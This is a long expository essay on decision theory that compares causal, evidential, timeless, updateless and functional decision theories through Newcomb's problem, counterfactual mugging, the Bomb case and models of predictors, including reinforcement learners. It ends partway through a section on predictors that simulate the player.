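# Decision procedures and strategies in models of predictors

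## Newcomb's problem and what a predictor might predict

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. A player may take one box or two, and a predictor has already filled the boxes based on its forecast of what the player will do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous with a 1969 article. Nozick heard about it from the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal at a cocktail party. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick later called it the most consequential party he had attended.

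Philosophers and forum writers have since built many problems around a predictor of this kind, often called Omega. They mostly argue about what the player should do. A less familiar question is what the predictor forecasts. It could be a single act, a strategy that covers everything the player might observe, or the workings of the computation the player uses to decide. The difference hardly matters in Newcomb's original problem, but it determines whether some later variants have an answer.

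### The boxes and the two arguments

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would two-box. The player knows all of this, and she knows that the predictor has already left and has a strong record. Nozick gave no figure for that record, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set it at 99% in *Functional Decision Theory*.

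The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is that, in each column, the payoff for two-boxing is $1,000 higher than the payoff for one-boxing. Two-boxing therefore *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it pays more whatever the predictor did. The player can no longer change what is in the opaque box, so giving up the extra $1,000 seems wasteful.

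The case for taking one box rests on how much each kind of player can expect to win. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a player who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. A player who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than chance.

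Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer is right. Professional philosophers were still split in a 2020 survey, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Much of the disagreement is about when a player may rely on dominance. The Stanford entry has an example where such reasoning fails. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying changes his chance of passing. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) made the same objection to two-boxing, arguing that the dominance argument depends on the state of the opaque box being probabilistically independent of the choice, which it is not. Two-boxers reply that studying causes passing,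 whereas taking one box does not cause anything to appear inside it. In their view, only causal influence invalidates a dominance argument, however strong the correlation. The philosopher Howard Sobel held this view even for a predictor that is certain to be right.

One-boxers also point out that they end up with more money. The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person can hardly be blamed for meeting such a predictor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal decision theorists accept that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, but still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. They therefore assess the disposition separately from the act, which matters for what follows.

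### Five decision theories

Under each of the following theories, the player should maximise expected payoff. The theories differ in what she should hold fixed when she imagines choosing differently.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the player chooses, so p is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it usually leaves the opaque box empty and the CDT player gets $1,000.

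Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and EDT recommends taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if a player is already certain she will take both boxes, EDT has her take both, because she gives one-boxing probability zero and therefore cannot work out what it would indicate.

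Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal. *Decision Theories*, a primer on the forum LessWrong, describes it in admittedly oversimplified terms as treating the player's ultimate decision as the cause of both her act and other agents' valid predictions of that act. If she imagines deciding differently, she must therefore imagine a different prediction too. The TDT player takes one box because, on this account, deciding to do so causes the box to be full.

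Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai's player is a program S that receives an input X, a record of all its memories and sensations, and must return an output. It considers what would follow from each possible output on X, in every program that runs S or something logically equivalent to S. A predictor with an accurate model of S is one of these programs, so if S outputs "one box", that box will be full, and UDT recommends taking one box. The theory is "updateless" because the player does not first use X to discard some possible worlds and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

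Functional decision theory (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares, belongs to the same family. A player who follows it treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who imagines one of them giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 should imagine the other giving that answer too. Likewise, if the player's function returned "two boxes", an accurate model of it would have returned "two boxes" yesterday. She calculates an expected $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz writes that an FDT player considers what would happen if A were the right choice according to FDT, while a CDT player considers what would happen if she chose A.

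A little notation shows how close some of these theories are. Write V for the payoff, E for expected value and a for an option. Leaving aside anything the player observes first, she maximises:

- under EDT, E(V | act = a);
- under CDT, E(V | do(act = a));
- under FDT, E(V | do(output of my decision function = a)).

The "do" is Judea Pearl's operator, which sets a variable to a value by intervention and recomputes only the things that depend on that variable. CDT applies it to the player's bodily act, which leaves the forecast unchanged, while FDT applies it to the function, so the forecast changes too. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT therefore requires the player to have a map of what depends on the output of a mathematical function, and that they know of no formal account of how to work one out from observation and experiment.

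EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing, but for different reasons, and they disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the player, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading of EDT, she abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares justify treating the two problems differently on the grounds that the predictor contains an accurate representation of the player's decision function and the lesion does not. Their case for one-boxing therefore depends on a claim about what the predictor has modelled.

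### Act, strategy, procedure, theory

Acts, strategies, decision procedures and decision theories are easy to confuse. An *act* is what the player does on one occasion, such as taking only the opaque box. A *strategy*, which many writers call a policy, is a function from each possible observation to an act or to probabilities over acts. A *decision procedure* is the computation that produces her behaviour. A *decision theory* is a general rule for what to choose in each decision problem.

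In the standard problem the player learns nothing new before choosing, so her strategy specifies only one choice and need not be distinguished from her act. The distinction matters when both boxes are transparent, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. The predictor now fills the second box if it forecasts that the player, *on seeing both boxes full*, would leave the $1,000 behind. If she doesn't randomize, she has four possible strategies, since she can take one box or two on seeing the million and one box or two on seeing the second box empty. If she sees it empty and takes both boxes, her act does not reveal what she would have done had it been full, which is what the predictor had to forecast.

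Even in the standard problem, two programs can have the same strategy but use different procedures. Program A calculates the expected payoff of each option from the predictor's accuracy, gets $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and returns the option with the higher payoff. Program B sorts the names "one box" and "two boxes" alphabetically and returns the first. Both return "one box" on every input, where the input can be anything that might vary between playings, such as the hour or the colour of the boxes. Their complete tables of inputs and outputs are therefore identical, which means they have the same strategy, although their procedures have almost nothing in common.

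The two programs match only on inputs that the problem allows. If the transparent box held $2,000,000, program A would take both boxes, while program B's choice would stay the same. If the second option were renamed "both boxes", only program B's choice would change, because *b* comes before *o*. The programs would therefore have different strategies if the amounts and labels counted among the things a player might observe. Saying that two players share a strategy assumes an agreed list of what they could encounter.

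Dai's theory already relies on something close to this distinction. A program S′ that always returns the same output as S is *logically equivalent* to S, even if its code is different, and a UDT player counts the effects of S′ among the consequences of her own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares use the alphabetical rule for another purpose. They imagine a reliable predictor that rewards agents who follow "alphabetical decision theory" and punishes everyone else. This predictor would reward program B and punish program A, even though the two behave identically in the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds only to a forecast of the player's decision, not to how she reached it.

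A decision theory is more general than any of these. Program A does the calculations that an EDT player would do, and an FDT player would reach the same two figures from a different supposition. The two theories therefore agree on the act and the strategy in Newcomb's problem, and a predictor that saw only behaviour could not tell their followers apart. Adopting a theory also doesn't settle every detail of the procedure, since one person can do the calculations on paper and another can look up the answer in a table that someone else compiled using the same theory.

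### Three open questions

A decision theory might prescribe an action, a policy, or a procedure for making decisions. *Decision Theories* defines a decision theory as an algorithm that takes an agent's knowledge and goals and returns "a particular action (or plan of actions)", which leaves open whether the output is a single act or a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares write their equations for single acts, but say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over whole policies, which makes a difference in certain problems with several agents. These options are easier to compare when the problem is written as a *world program*, which calls the player's strategy one or more times and returns a payoff.

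Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model of the player, a set of notes or a computer simulation. Any of these is enough for Newcomb's problem, but they don't all carry the same information. Notes on past behaviour may support a forecast of one act and little else. A simulation that the predictor can run on any input gives it the player's whole strategy, and a copy of the player's source code would let it tell program A from program B.

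The answers also affect problems that look paradoxical or rigged. In some, the forecast and the behaviour seem unable to agree, so it is unclear what happens. Others seem designed to embarrass one particular theory. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a forum post, presents some in which TDT does worse than an inferior rival, and raises the question whether they are unfair in a way that Newcomb's problem is not. The difficulty, as the post notes, is that defenders of CDT have always said exactly this about Newcomb's problem, that "Omega is rewarding irrationality". A defender of TDT who wants to use the complaint needs a test that counts the new problems as unfair but not Newcomb's. The obvious candidate is whether the payoffs depend on the player's action, actual or predicted, or on the procedure that led her to it.

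## Whether a decision theory should output an act, a strategy or a procedure

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the player can see the million, she might ask a decision theory for one of three things: which boxes to take now, what to do on each thing she could have seen, or which program to run. These requests correspond to three kinds of function:

- A theory of acts maps a problem to an act: T(problem) = a. The problem includes whatever the player has already observed.
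- A theory of strategies maps a world and a preference ordering to a strategy: T(W, ≽) = s.
- A theory of procedures maps a world and a preference ordering to a program: T(W, ≽) = p. The player then runs p.

In a theory of strategies, the world W is a function from strategies to outcomes. The theory picks the strategy s whose outcome W(s) ranks highest in the preference ordering. Where chance plays a part, W returns probabilities of outcomes and the player compares expected payoffs. The predictor is part of W, so it can look up what s prescribes on any observation, including observations the player never makes. It knows nothing else about the player, because W receives only s.

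In Newcomb's original problem with a perfect predictor, W uses s twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to determine which boxes the player takes. If she doesn't randomize, both uses give the same result, so W(one box) = $1,000,000, W(two boxes) = $1,000, and no strategy leads to $1,001,000 or $0. A causal decision theorist may object that this format settles the argument in advance, because the case for two-boxing compares taking one box with taking two when the contents are already fixed, and in W the act can't vary while the contents stay fixed.

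### Wei Dai's world programs

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the usual starting point for this way of writing problems, treats the physical universe as a program that calls the player, S, as a subroutine. The player may not know which program describes her universe, so she has a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function U that scores every combination of ways they might run.

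For each possible output Y, she supposes that S returns Y on her input X and forms a probability P_Y for each combination of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ that might follow. She then returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

The supposition also covers programs that are not exact copies of S. Dai mentions a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output, and another that agrees with S on only some inputs. An imperfect predictor can therefore also vary with Y. He leaves two large problems unsolved. One is how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that the player has not yet computed, which he delegates to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". The other is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

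One of Dai's examples shows that a player can reason this way without giving up ordinary learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the player states a probability that the next ball will be red, and she scores the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that comes out. The world program calls S with the history of draws. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red, and the first three best answers are 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8, the same as if she had updated on each draw.

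Her answer after a given history affects her score only in the orderings of the balls that begin with that history. If r of the n remaining balls are red, a fraction r/n of those orderings continue with red. She therefore picks q to maximise (r/n) log q + (1 − r/n) log(1 − q), which peaks at q = r/n. She never discards an ordering, but those that contradict her observations don't affect her choice.

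*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a post by the LessWrong user AlephNeil, states the general condition under which a player can safely choose one act at a time. If she never forgets anything and the only moves in the game are hers and chance's, she can update on what she sees and work backwards from the end of the game without losing anything. This stops being true once the game contains what the post calls "telepathic robots", such as predictors, whose moves depend on what she would do on some observation, whether or not she ever makes it.

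### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging is the standard case in which updating and choosing in advance lead to different choices. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

Dai writes the problem as a program. Here is a simplified version with a perfect predictor, which takes the strategy s as an argument:

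```
def world(s, coin):
    would_pay = (s("heads") == "pay")
    if coin == "heads":
        return -100 if would_pay else 0
    return 10000 if would_pay else 0
```

The program consults s on the input "heads" whichever way the coin lands. A strategy of paying is therefore worth an average of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a strategy of refusing is worth $0. Dai's own version gives the player $100 to start with, which raises the averages to $5,050 and $100 but leaves the difference the same. If the predictor is imperfect and forecasts correctly with probability q, paying is worth $5,000q − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%.

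A player who updates on the coin gives no weight, after seeing heads, to the $10,000 she could have won only on tails. Paying now costs her $100 and refusing costs nothing, so under both CDT and EDT, applied to the act after she sees heads, she should refuse. Dai's player pays because she still cares about the run of the program in which the coin lands tails, and the result of that run depends on what S returns on "heads".

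A CDT player can recognize the advantage. Before the toss, she would give up any sum below $4,950 for a device that forced her to pay on heads, as long as Omega made its forecast afterwards and took the device into account. The 2012 post *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes the newer theories in these terms, as behaving the way a CDT player would wish she had committed herself to behave. Under those theories, she should pay even if nobody offered her the device.

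AlephNeil argues for paying on the grounds that the problem is equivalent to a simpler one. In the simpler problem, the player herself takes the place of Omega's forecast on tails. She has the same information she would have had on heads, and her answer decides whether she gets the $10,000. She has to give one answer without knowing which way the coin fell, and almost anyone would say "pay". The equivalence rests on strong premises, which the post states. There must be no difference in principle between the player and an automaton that functions identically, and both results of the toss must in some sense occur. Someone who thinks that the tails branch did not happen has no reason to accept the substitution.

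Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure without a coin. A driver finds the player stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he can tell that she will pay him once they arrive. In a reply to a reader, AlephNeil assigns payoffs: 0 for staying in the desert, 10 for reaching town, and a loss of 1 for paying. Once in town, she gets 9 if she pays and 10 if she refuses, so refusing looks better. As a strategy, though, paying is worth 9 and refusing is worth 0, because a player who would refuse never gets to town. The advantage of paying is harder to dismiss here as something that happens only in an unrealised branch, since the player who pays is alive in town because she follows that strategy.

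### Two copies with different labels

An agent following Dai's 2009 theory pays in the mugging, but the theory still outputs an act. Its formula compares the possible outputs for the one input X that the player has received. In February 2010 Dai published a correction, "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy", with an example in which choosing an output for that input alone is not enough.

Omega copies the player and gives one copy the label 1 and the other the label 2. Each copy sees her own label and must answer A or B without communicating. If the answers differ, each copy gets $10. If they match, neither gets anything. A strategy has to specify an answer for each label, so there are four that don't randomize:

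| Answer on label 1 | Answer on label 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The table shows that one of the middle rows is best, but neither copy can find her way there by evaluating her own answer alone. The copy with label 1 needs to know what would follow if S returned A on "1", and that depends on what S returns on "2". If the other answer would be the same as hers, both options pay nothing. If it would be the opposite of hers, both options pay $10. In either case she has no reason to prefer one option, so she falls back on some default, such as the option that comes first in the alphabet. The copy with label 2 goes through the same steps and reaches the same default, so they both say A.

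Flipping a coin would help a little, since two independent coins differ half the time and each copy would expect $5. Dai's repair does better by having the player first pick the best whole strategy and then look up its entry for the label she has seen. The two middle rows tie. The alphabetical default, which made the copies fail before, now makes both pick the row that starts with A, so the copy with label 1 says A and the copy with label 2 says B.

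This is a good reason to make the output a strategy. The copies have the same aims and run the same code, and no perfect predictor is involved. They fail because each treats the other entry in the table as a consequence of her own, when the player was free to set both. A comment under the 2009 post had already proposed something close to this fix. In its hypothetical, the player's creator has unlimited time to write a lookup table with the best output for every possible input, and the player returns whatever that table would contain for X.

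Choosing a strategy can require searching far more options than choosing an act. With m possible acts and k possible observations, there are m^k strategies that don't randomize. If a player observes the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible observations. With two acts, that makes 2^1,024 strategies, too many for a player with limited computing power to compare one by one.

Having a decision theory output a strategy also leaves open how to evaluate that strategy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the two questions, classifying six theories along two axes. A theory is evidential, causal or functional, depending on what it has the player suppose. It is also either updateless, if she selects the whole decision rule without conditioning on her observation, or updateful, if she conditions on it. Updateless CDT and updateless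 EDT both take one box in both of the paper's box problems, but when the options are to cooperate or defect with a similar player, updateless EDT cooperates and updateless CDT defects. Updateless CDT defects because intervening on the player's rule changes what a predictor will later read from it, but does not change the similar player's rule.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a theory of acts could justify the strategy that looks best in advance. In its model, the player chooses probabilities over acts, and each of several "dependants" behaves according to some function of that choice. A dependant whose function is the identity is effectively a copy of the player, and a predictor can be another dependant. If the player is unsure which dependant she is, a causal calculation may already account for the predictor's behaviour,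 though it is an open question in the paper whether that is enough to justify the strategy.

### Why not choose the program?

Even if strategies are better outputs than acts, it doesn't follow that procedures are better than strategies. A theory that outputs procedures can distinguish between those that carry out the same strategy, but the distinction matters only if the outcome depends on which one the agent uses.

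*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a machine that might overheat, in a setting where some actions require more computation than others. Two programs could then return the same answer on every input while only one of them damages the hardware. Both programs implement the same strategy, or function from observations to acts, so a theory that evaluates only strategies cannot be used to choose between them.

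The procedure Soares and Fallenstein want is an idealized process that takes a description of an environment and one of the agents within it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. Nobody could run this process. Its purpose is to define the best decision, and they argue that someone who cannot define it is probably not ready to build heuristics that approximate it in an AI system. This procedure is the decision theory itself, and it returns an act, though they also explore selecting whole policies as a promising improvement.

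A world program W(s) takes the agent's strategy s as an argument. Soares and Fallenstein start instead with an environment that already contains the agent, so it has no such argument. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, the agent will do exactly one thing, and it is unclear what it would mean for her to do something else. Anyone who writes the world as a function of s has already assumed an answer to this question by deciding which parts of the world to replace when s changes.

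Whoever writes W can easily misjudge which parts of it should call s. Suppose the predictor contains a disguised copy of the player's code, and the writer fails to replace that copy with a call to s. W will then pair each new strategy with the old forecast, and two-boxing will appear to dominate again. Dai's "mathematical intuition" is supposed to discover such connections for the player. In a theory of strategies, whoever describes the problem must already have found them all, which is reasonable for a thought experiment but much less so for the physical world.

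The right program can also depend on when someone chooses it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, in which mutual cooperation pays each 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates, CDT values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it always recommends defection. Soares and Fallenstein think this is the right advice for a programmer who can alter one agent after the copying, but a mistake for a programmer who is writing the code that both agents will run. For a function from worlds to programs, W therefore has to include this timing.

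Another drawback of theories of procedures is that W receives the program itself, so payoffs can depend on any feature of the code, including those that have nothing to do with choosing well. If W receives only a strategy, two programs that behave identically always get the same payoff. This rules out the overheating machine, but also predictors that reward players for reasoning in a particular way.

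### Dispositions worth having

Many philosophers accept the arithmetic in these examples but deny that it shows what a player should do. Richard Chappell, for example, holds that a disposition can be worth having and still lead to irrational acts. On this view, it is good to have adopted the strategy of paying in a counterfactual mugging, just as it can be good to have a fearsome temper that deters thieves. It doesn't follow that paying is rational once the coin has landed heads, just as the temper's usefulness doesn't make it rational to smash up one's own shop during a robbery.

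Soares and Fallenstein's "counterfactual blackmail" shows that the distinction can matter a great deal. A researcher who can perfectly predict a trading program builds a virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not have released it if the program's strategy had been to refuse. Chappell's distinction lets a causal decision theorist accept every step of this argument and hold that the owner should install a program that refuses, even though the program would be acting irrationally if it refused after a release.

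EDT has a similar weakness, which makes it harder to blame the gap on causal reasoning. In "evidential blackmail", from the same paper, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the program $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the program would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would not. EDT recommends paying because payment is evidence that there is no scandal, even though paying has no effect on whether there is one. On average, a strategy of paying costs $100.2 million (0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million), while refusing costs $0.6 million.

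A theory of strategies avoids both losses, but the objection is to inferring "this act is rational" from "this strategy is best". The two claims usually agree, but they can conflict when a predictor is involved. Wolfgang Schwarz raises this objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he denies that a choice is rational merely because players who make it fare better. He also makes the technical objection that FDT requires the player to suppose something impossible, namely that a mathematical function which in fact returns A returns B instead. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap in the theory.

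Schwarz suggests a more modest supposition, that the player is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. This supposition is possible because such agents could exist. A theory of strategies can easily adopt it, because W is defined for every strategy and the player only has to compare its values. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes how someone could measure the relevant dependence by randomly assigning decision rules to observed agents and seeing what follows. That partly answers Schwarz's technical complaint. It doesn't address his complaint about rationality, since an experiment can show how each kind of agent fares but not whether an agent of a successful kind is acting rationally on a particular occasion.

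The philosopher William MacAskill designed his Bomb case, published in a 2019 critique of FDT, to make that complaint vivid. The player must take one of two open boxes. Taking the Right box costs her $100. The Left box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it forecast that she would take Right. It left a note telling her that it had forecast Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The player is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

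FDT recommends Left. If the simulated player saw the same note, a player whose strategy is to take Left dies with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise keeps her $100, while a player whose strategy is to take Right always pays $100. Taking Left is the better strategy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. Yet the player can see the bomb and knows that taking Left will kill her. MacAskill argues that when someone is certain what each option will bring, she should take the one with the better result. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100.

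Defenders of FDT answer that the case assumes the predictor has already made an almost impossible error. Out of a trillion trillion players who would take Left, about one finds a bomb there, and the rest save $100. People run far greater risks of death to save that much when they drive across town to a cheaper shop. This is a good reason to prefer the strategy of taking Left, and MacAskill could accept that. It is less clearly a reason for the unlucky player to take Left, since she already knows that she is the exception.

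One response is to stop treating the theories as rivals. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* responds to the complaint that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". It supposes for the sake of argument that LessWrong's writers were never doing decision theory, and renames their subject "commitment theory". Its example is a near-perfect predictor that threatens to publish something embarrassing unless the player pays $100. If the predictor threatens only people it expects to pay, a reliable commitment to refuse prevents the threat. CDT can then describe what is best once a threat has arrived, while commitment theory describes what it was best to be committed to.

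This makes the disagreement about Bomb much less puzzling, but it also gives up what was distinctive about UDT. The player in a counterfactual mugging has made no commitment, and may never have heard of Omega before it asked for the money. Under Dai's theory, she pays anyway, because she chooses now by a calculation that she could have done earlier. If the subject is commitment, we still need to explain why she should honour a commitment she would have made but didn't.

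The LessWrong post *coherent care* rejects this kind of compromise. It accepts that a theory may be useful for advising someone at a moment of choice, but argues that a decision problem is more than that moment, even if the player chooses only once. It describes an agent as centrally a collection of related decisions held together by a continuity of purpose. On this view, evaluating one of those decisions without the rest leaves out part of what makes it an agent's decision.

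The two copies fit this description well. Each answer makes sense only when the player considers both, and no one would call it irrational for the copy with label 2 to say B because her counterpart says A. Bomb is a harder test because MacAskill stipulates that the player will face no later predictions and has nobody left to deal with. Her decision could be related to only one other, which the predictor's simulation made long ago. Whether that decision was hers or merely a fact about a machine that resembled her depends on what the predictor ran.

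## Three models of a predictor

MacAskill's Bomb case specifies that the predictor simulated the player. Most versions of Newcomb's problem don't specify the method, although it can change what the player should do. A predictor might read her strategy, run a copy of her deliberation, or look up what similar people usually choose. All three methods could be right far more often than chance, but they differ in whether the prediction would have changed if the player had been disposed to choose differently.

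### A predictor that reads the strategy

In the first model, the predictor can look up what the player's strategy prescribes but can't see how she arrives at it. The predictor in a world program has the same kind of access, which a programmer would call an opaque function call.

If the player randomizes, the call could return either a single act drawn from her strategy or the strategy's probabilities. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that even someone who has an agent's source code may be unable to extract these probabilities exactly, but can always estimate them by running the code many times.

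Suppose the player takes one box with probability p. The predictor draws one act from her strategy and forecasts that act with probability a, and the other act otherwise. It therefore forecasts one-boxing with probability

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

The player always gets whatever is in the opaque box, plus $1,000 if she takes both, so her expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + $1,000 × (1 − p).

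Raising p, the probability of one-boxing, from 0 to 1 changes the expected payoff by $1,000,000 × (2a − 1) − $1,000, where a is the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is therefore the better strategy whenever a is above 0.5005. With a 75% accurate predictor, for instance, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. Because the expected payoff is linear in p, a mixed strategy never beats both pure strategies.

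The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes. If the opaque box may hold M and the transparent box holds K, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy, a, is above ½ + K/(2M). When M is ten times K, the threshold is 0.55, and Neal (2026) gives the same figure in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks that many people would still take one. Several philosophers have discussed the problem with a predictor that is 90% reliable.

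The meaning of "accuracy" is also less clear when players randomize. In one of Neal's examples, half of all players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can always tell the two kinds apart forecasts one box for the first kind and two for the second, and is right 80% of the time. But a player who knows she is of the first kind can work out that the million is in the box, so the forecast is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes two. Since she already knows the forecast from her strategy, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes.

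The rule for filling the box matters too. Nozick had the predictor leave it empty for anyone who randomizes. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has the predictor fill it with probability p, the player's probability of taking only that box. Another possible rule is to fill it whenever p is at least one half. The player then does best by setting p at exactly one half, for an expected $1,000,500. If p must be strictly above one half, she can get as close to $1,000,500 as she likes but never reach it. Each strategy still has a definite payoff, but none is best, because the expected payoff jumps at one half.

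### What a learner does against it

Bell and colleagues study these situations as *Newcomblike decision processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, acts, and rules that determine which state and reward follow each act. In a Newcomblike process, those rules can also depend on the agent's whole policy. In one of their examples, a self-driving car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days. Other drivers cannot tell which days those are, so caution looks like a good choice. But if they know the car is cautious every day, they cut in front of it.

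In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. For any fixed p, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 more. But the policy's average payoff over both choices is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

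The learners in the paper keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it ever takes must be at least as good as any alternative, given that the learner follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner ends up with 5 instead of the 10 it could have had.

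The learner compares acts while its policy stays roughly fixed, so it never measures what a change of policy would earn. Its choice of two boxes therefore doesn't show that two-boxing is rational. In other studies that Bell and colleagues mention, the learner scores whole policies and usually arrives at the one with the highest evidential expected value. They also note that if the predictor forecasts the act itself rather than the policy, with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. A learner that compares acts should then come to prefer one box, provided the accuracy is above 75%, the threshold for prizes of 10 and 5.

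Some learners never converge to a policy. In Death in Damascus, the player chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts she will be. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that almost always takes the act it ranks highest, and explores at random less and less often, cannot converge to this even split. In an asymmetric version, where the right mixture is Aleppo two thirds of the time, learners that randomize more smoothly usually reached it as long as their randomness faded slowly. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which these smoother learners almost surely never converge, even though a ratifiable policy exists. They prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. If they change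 abruptly, as in the one-half rule, there may be none.

### Whether the problem is now a game

One could argue that the player is playing a game rather than facing a decision problem, since this predictor responds to her plans. In an ordinary decision problem, the state of the world may be unknown, but it doesn't respond to her plans.

Suppose the predictor's only goal is to be right. If the predictor and the player each choose without seeing the other's choice, two-boxing dominates for the player, so the predictor forecasts two boxes and she gets $1,000. If the predictor sees her strategy before responding, she is the leader in a *Stackelberg game* and can get the million by committing to one box. CDT's advice fits the first game, and the strategy model's advice fits the second. The description "a predictor has forecast your choice" does not specify which game she is in.

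The comparison with games is limited because, as Bell and colleagues point out, the other players in a game choose their best responses, whereas a Newcomblike process can react to the agent's policy in any way. The human drivers in their example may misjudge small risks of a crash, and Omega has no obvious reason to give away $10,000 in counterfactual mugging. Treating these problems as games means inventing preferences for the predictor, but the player's best strategy doesn't depend on those preferences once she knows how the predictor will respond.

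### A predictor that runs the player

In the second model, the predictor runs a copy of the player and fills the opaque box according to what the copy does. The result is a single act, as with the opaque call. But running her whole procedure may create someone who goes through the same deliberation, and then the player can't tell whether she is the copy.

This gives a CDT player a causal reason to take one box. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If she is the real player, it costs her $1,000. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, she values one-boxing over two-boxing at

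½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

She doesn't need to think the two equally likely. With these prizes, any probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the copy is enough.

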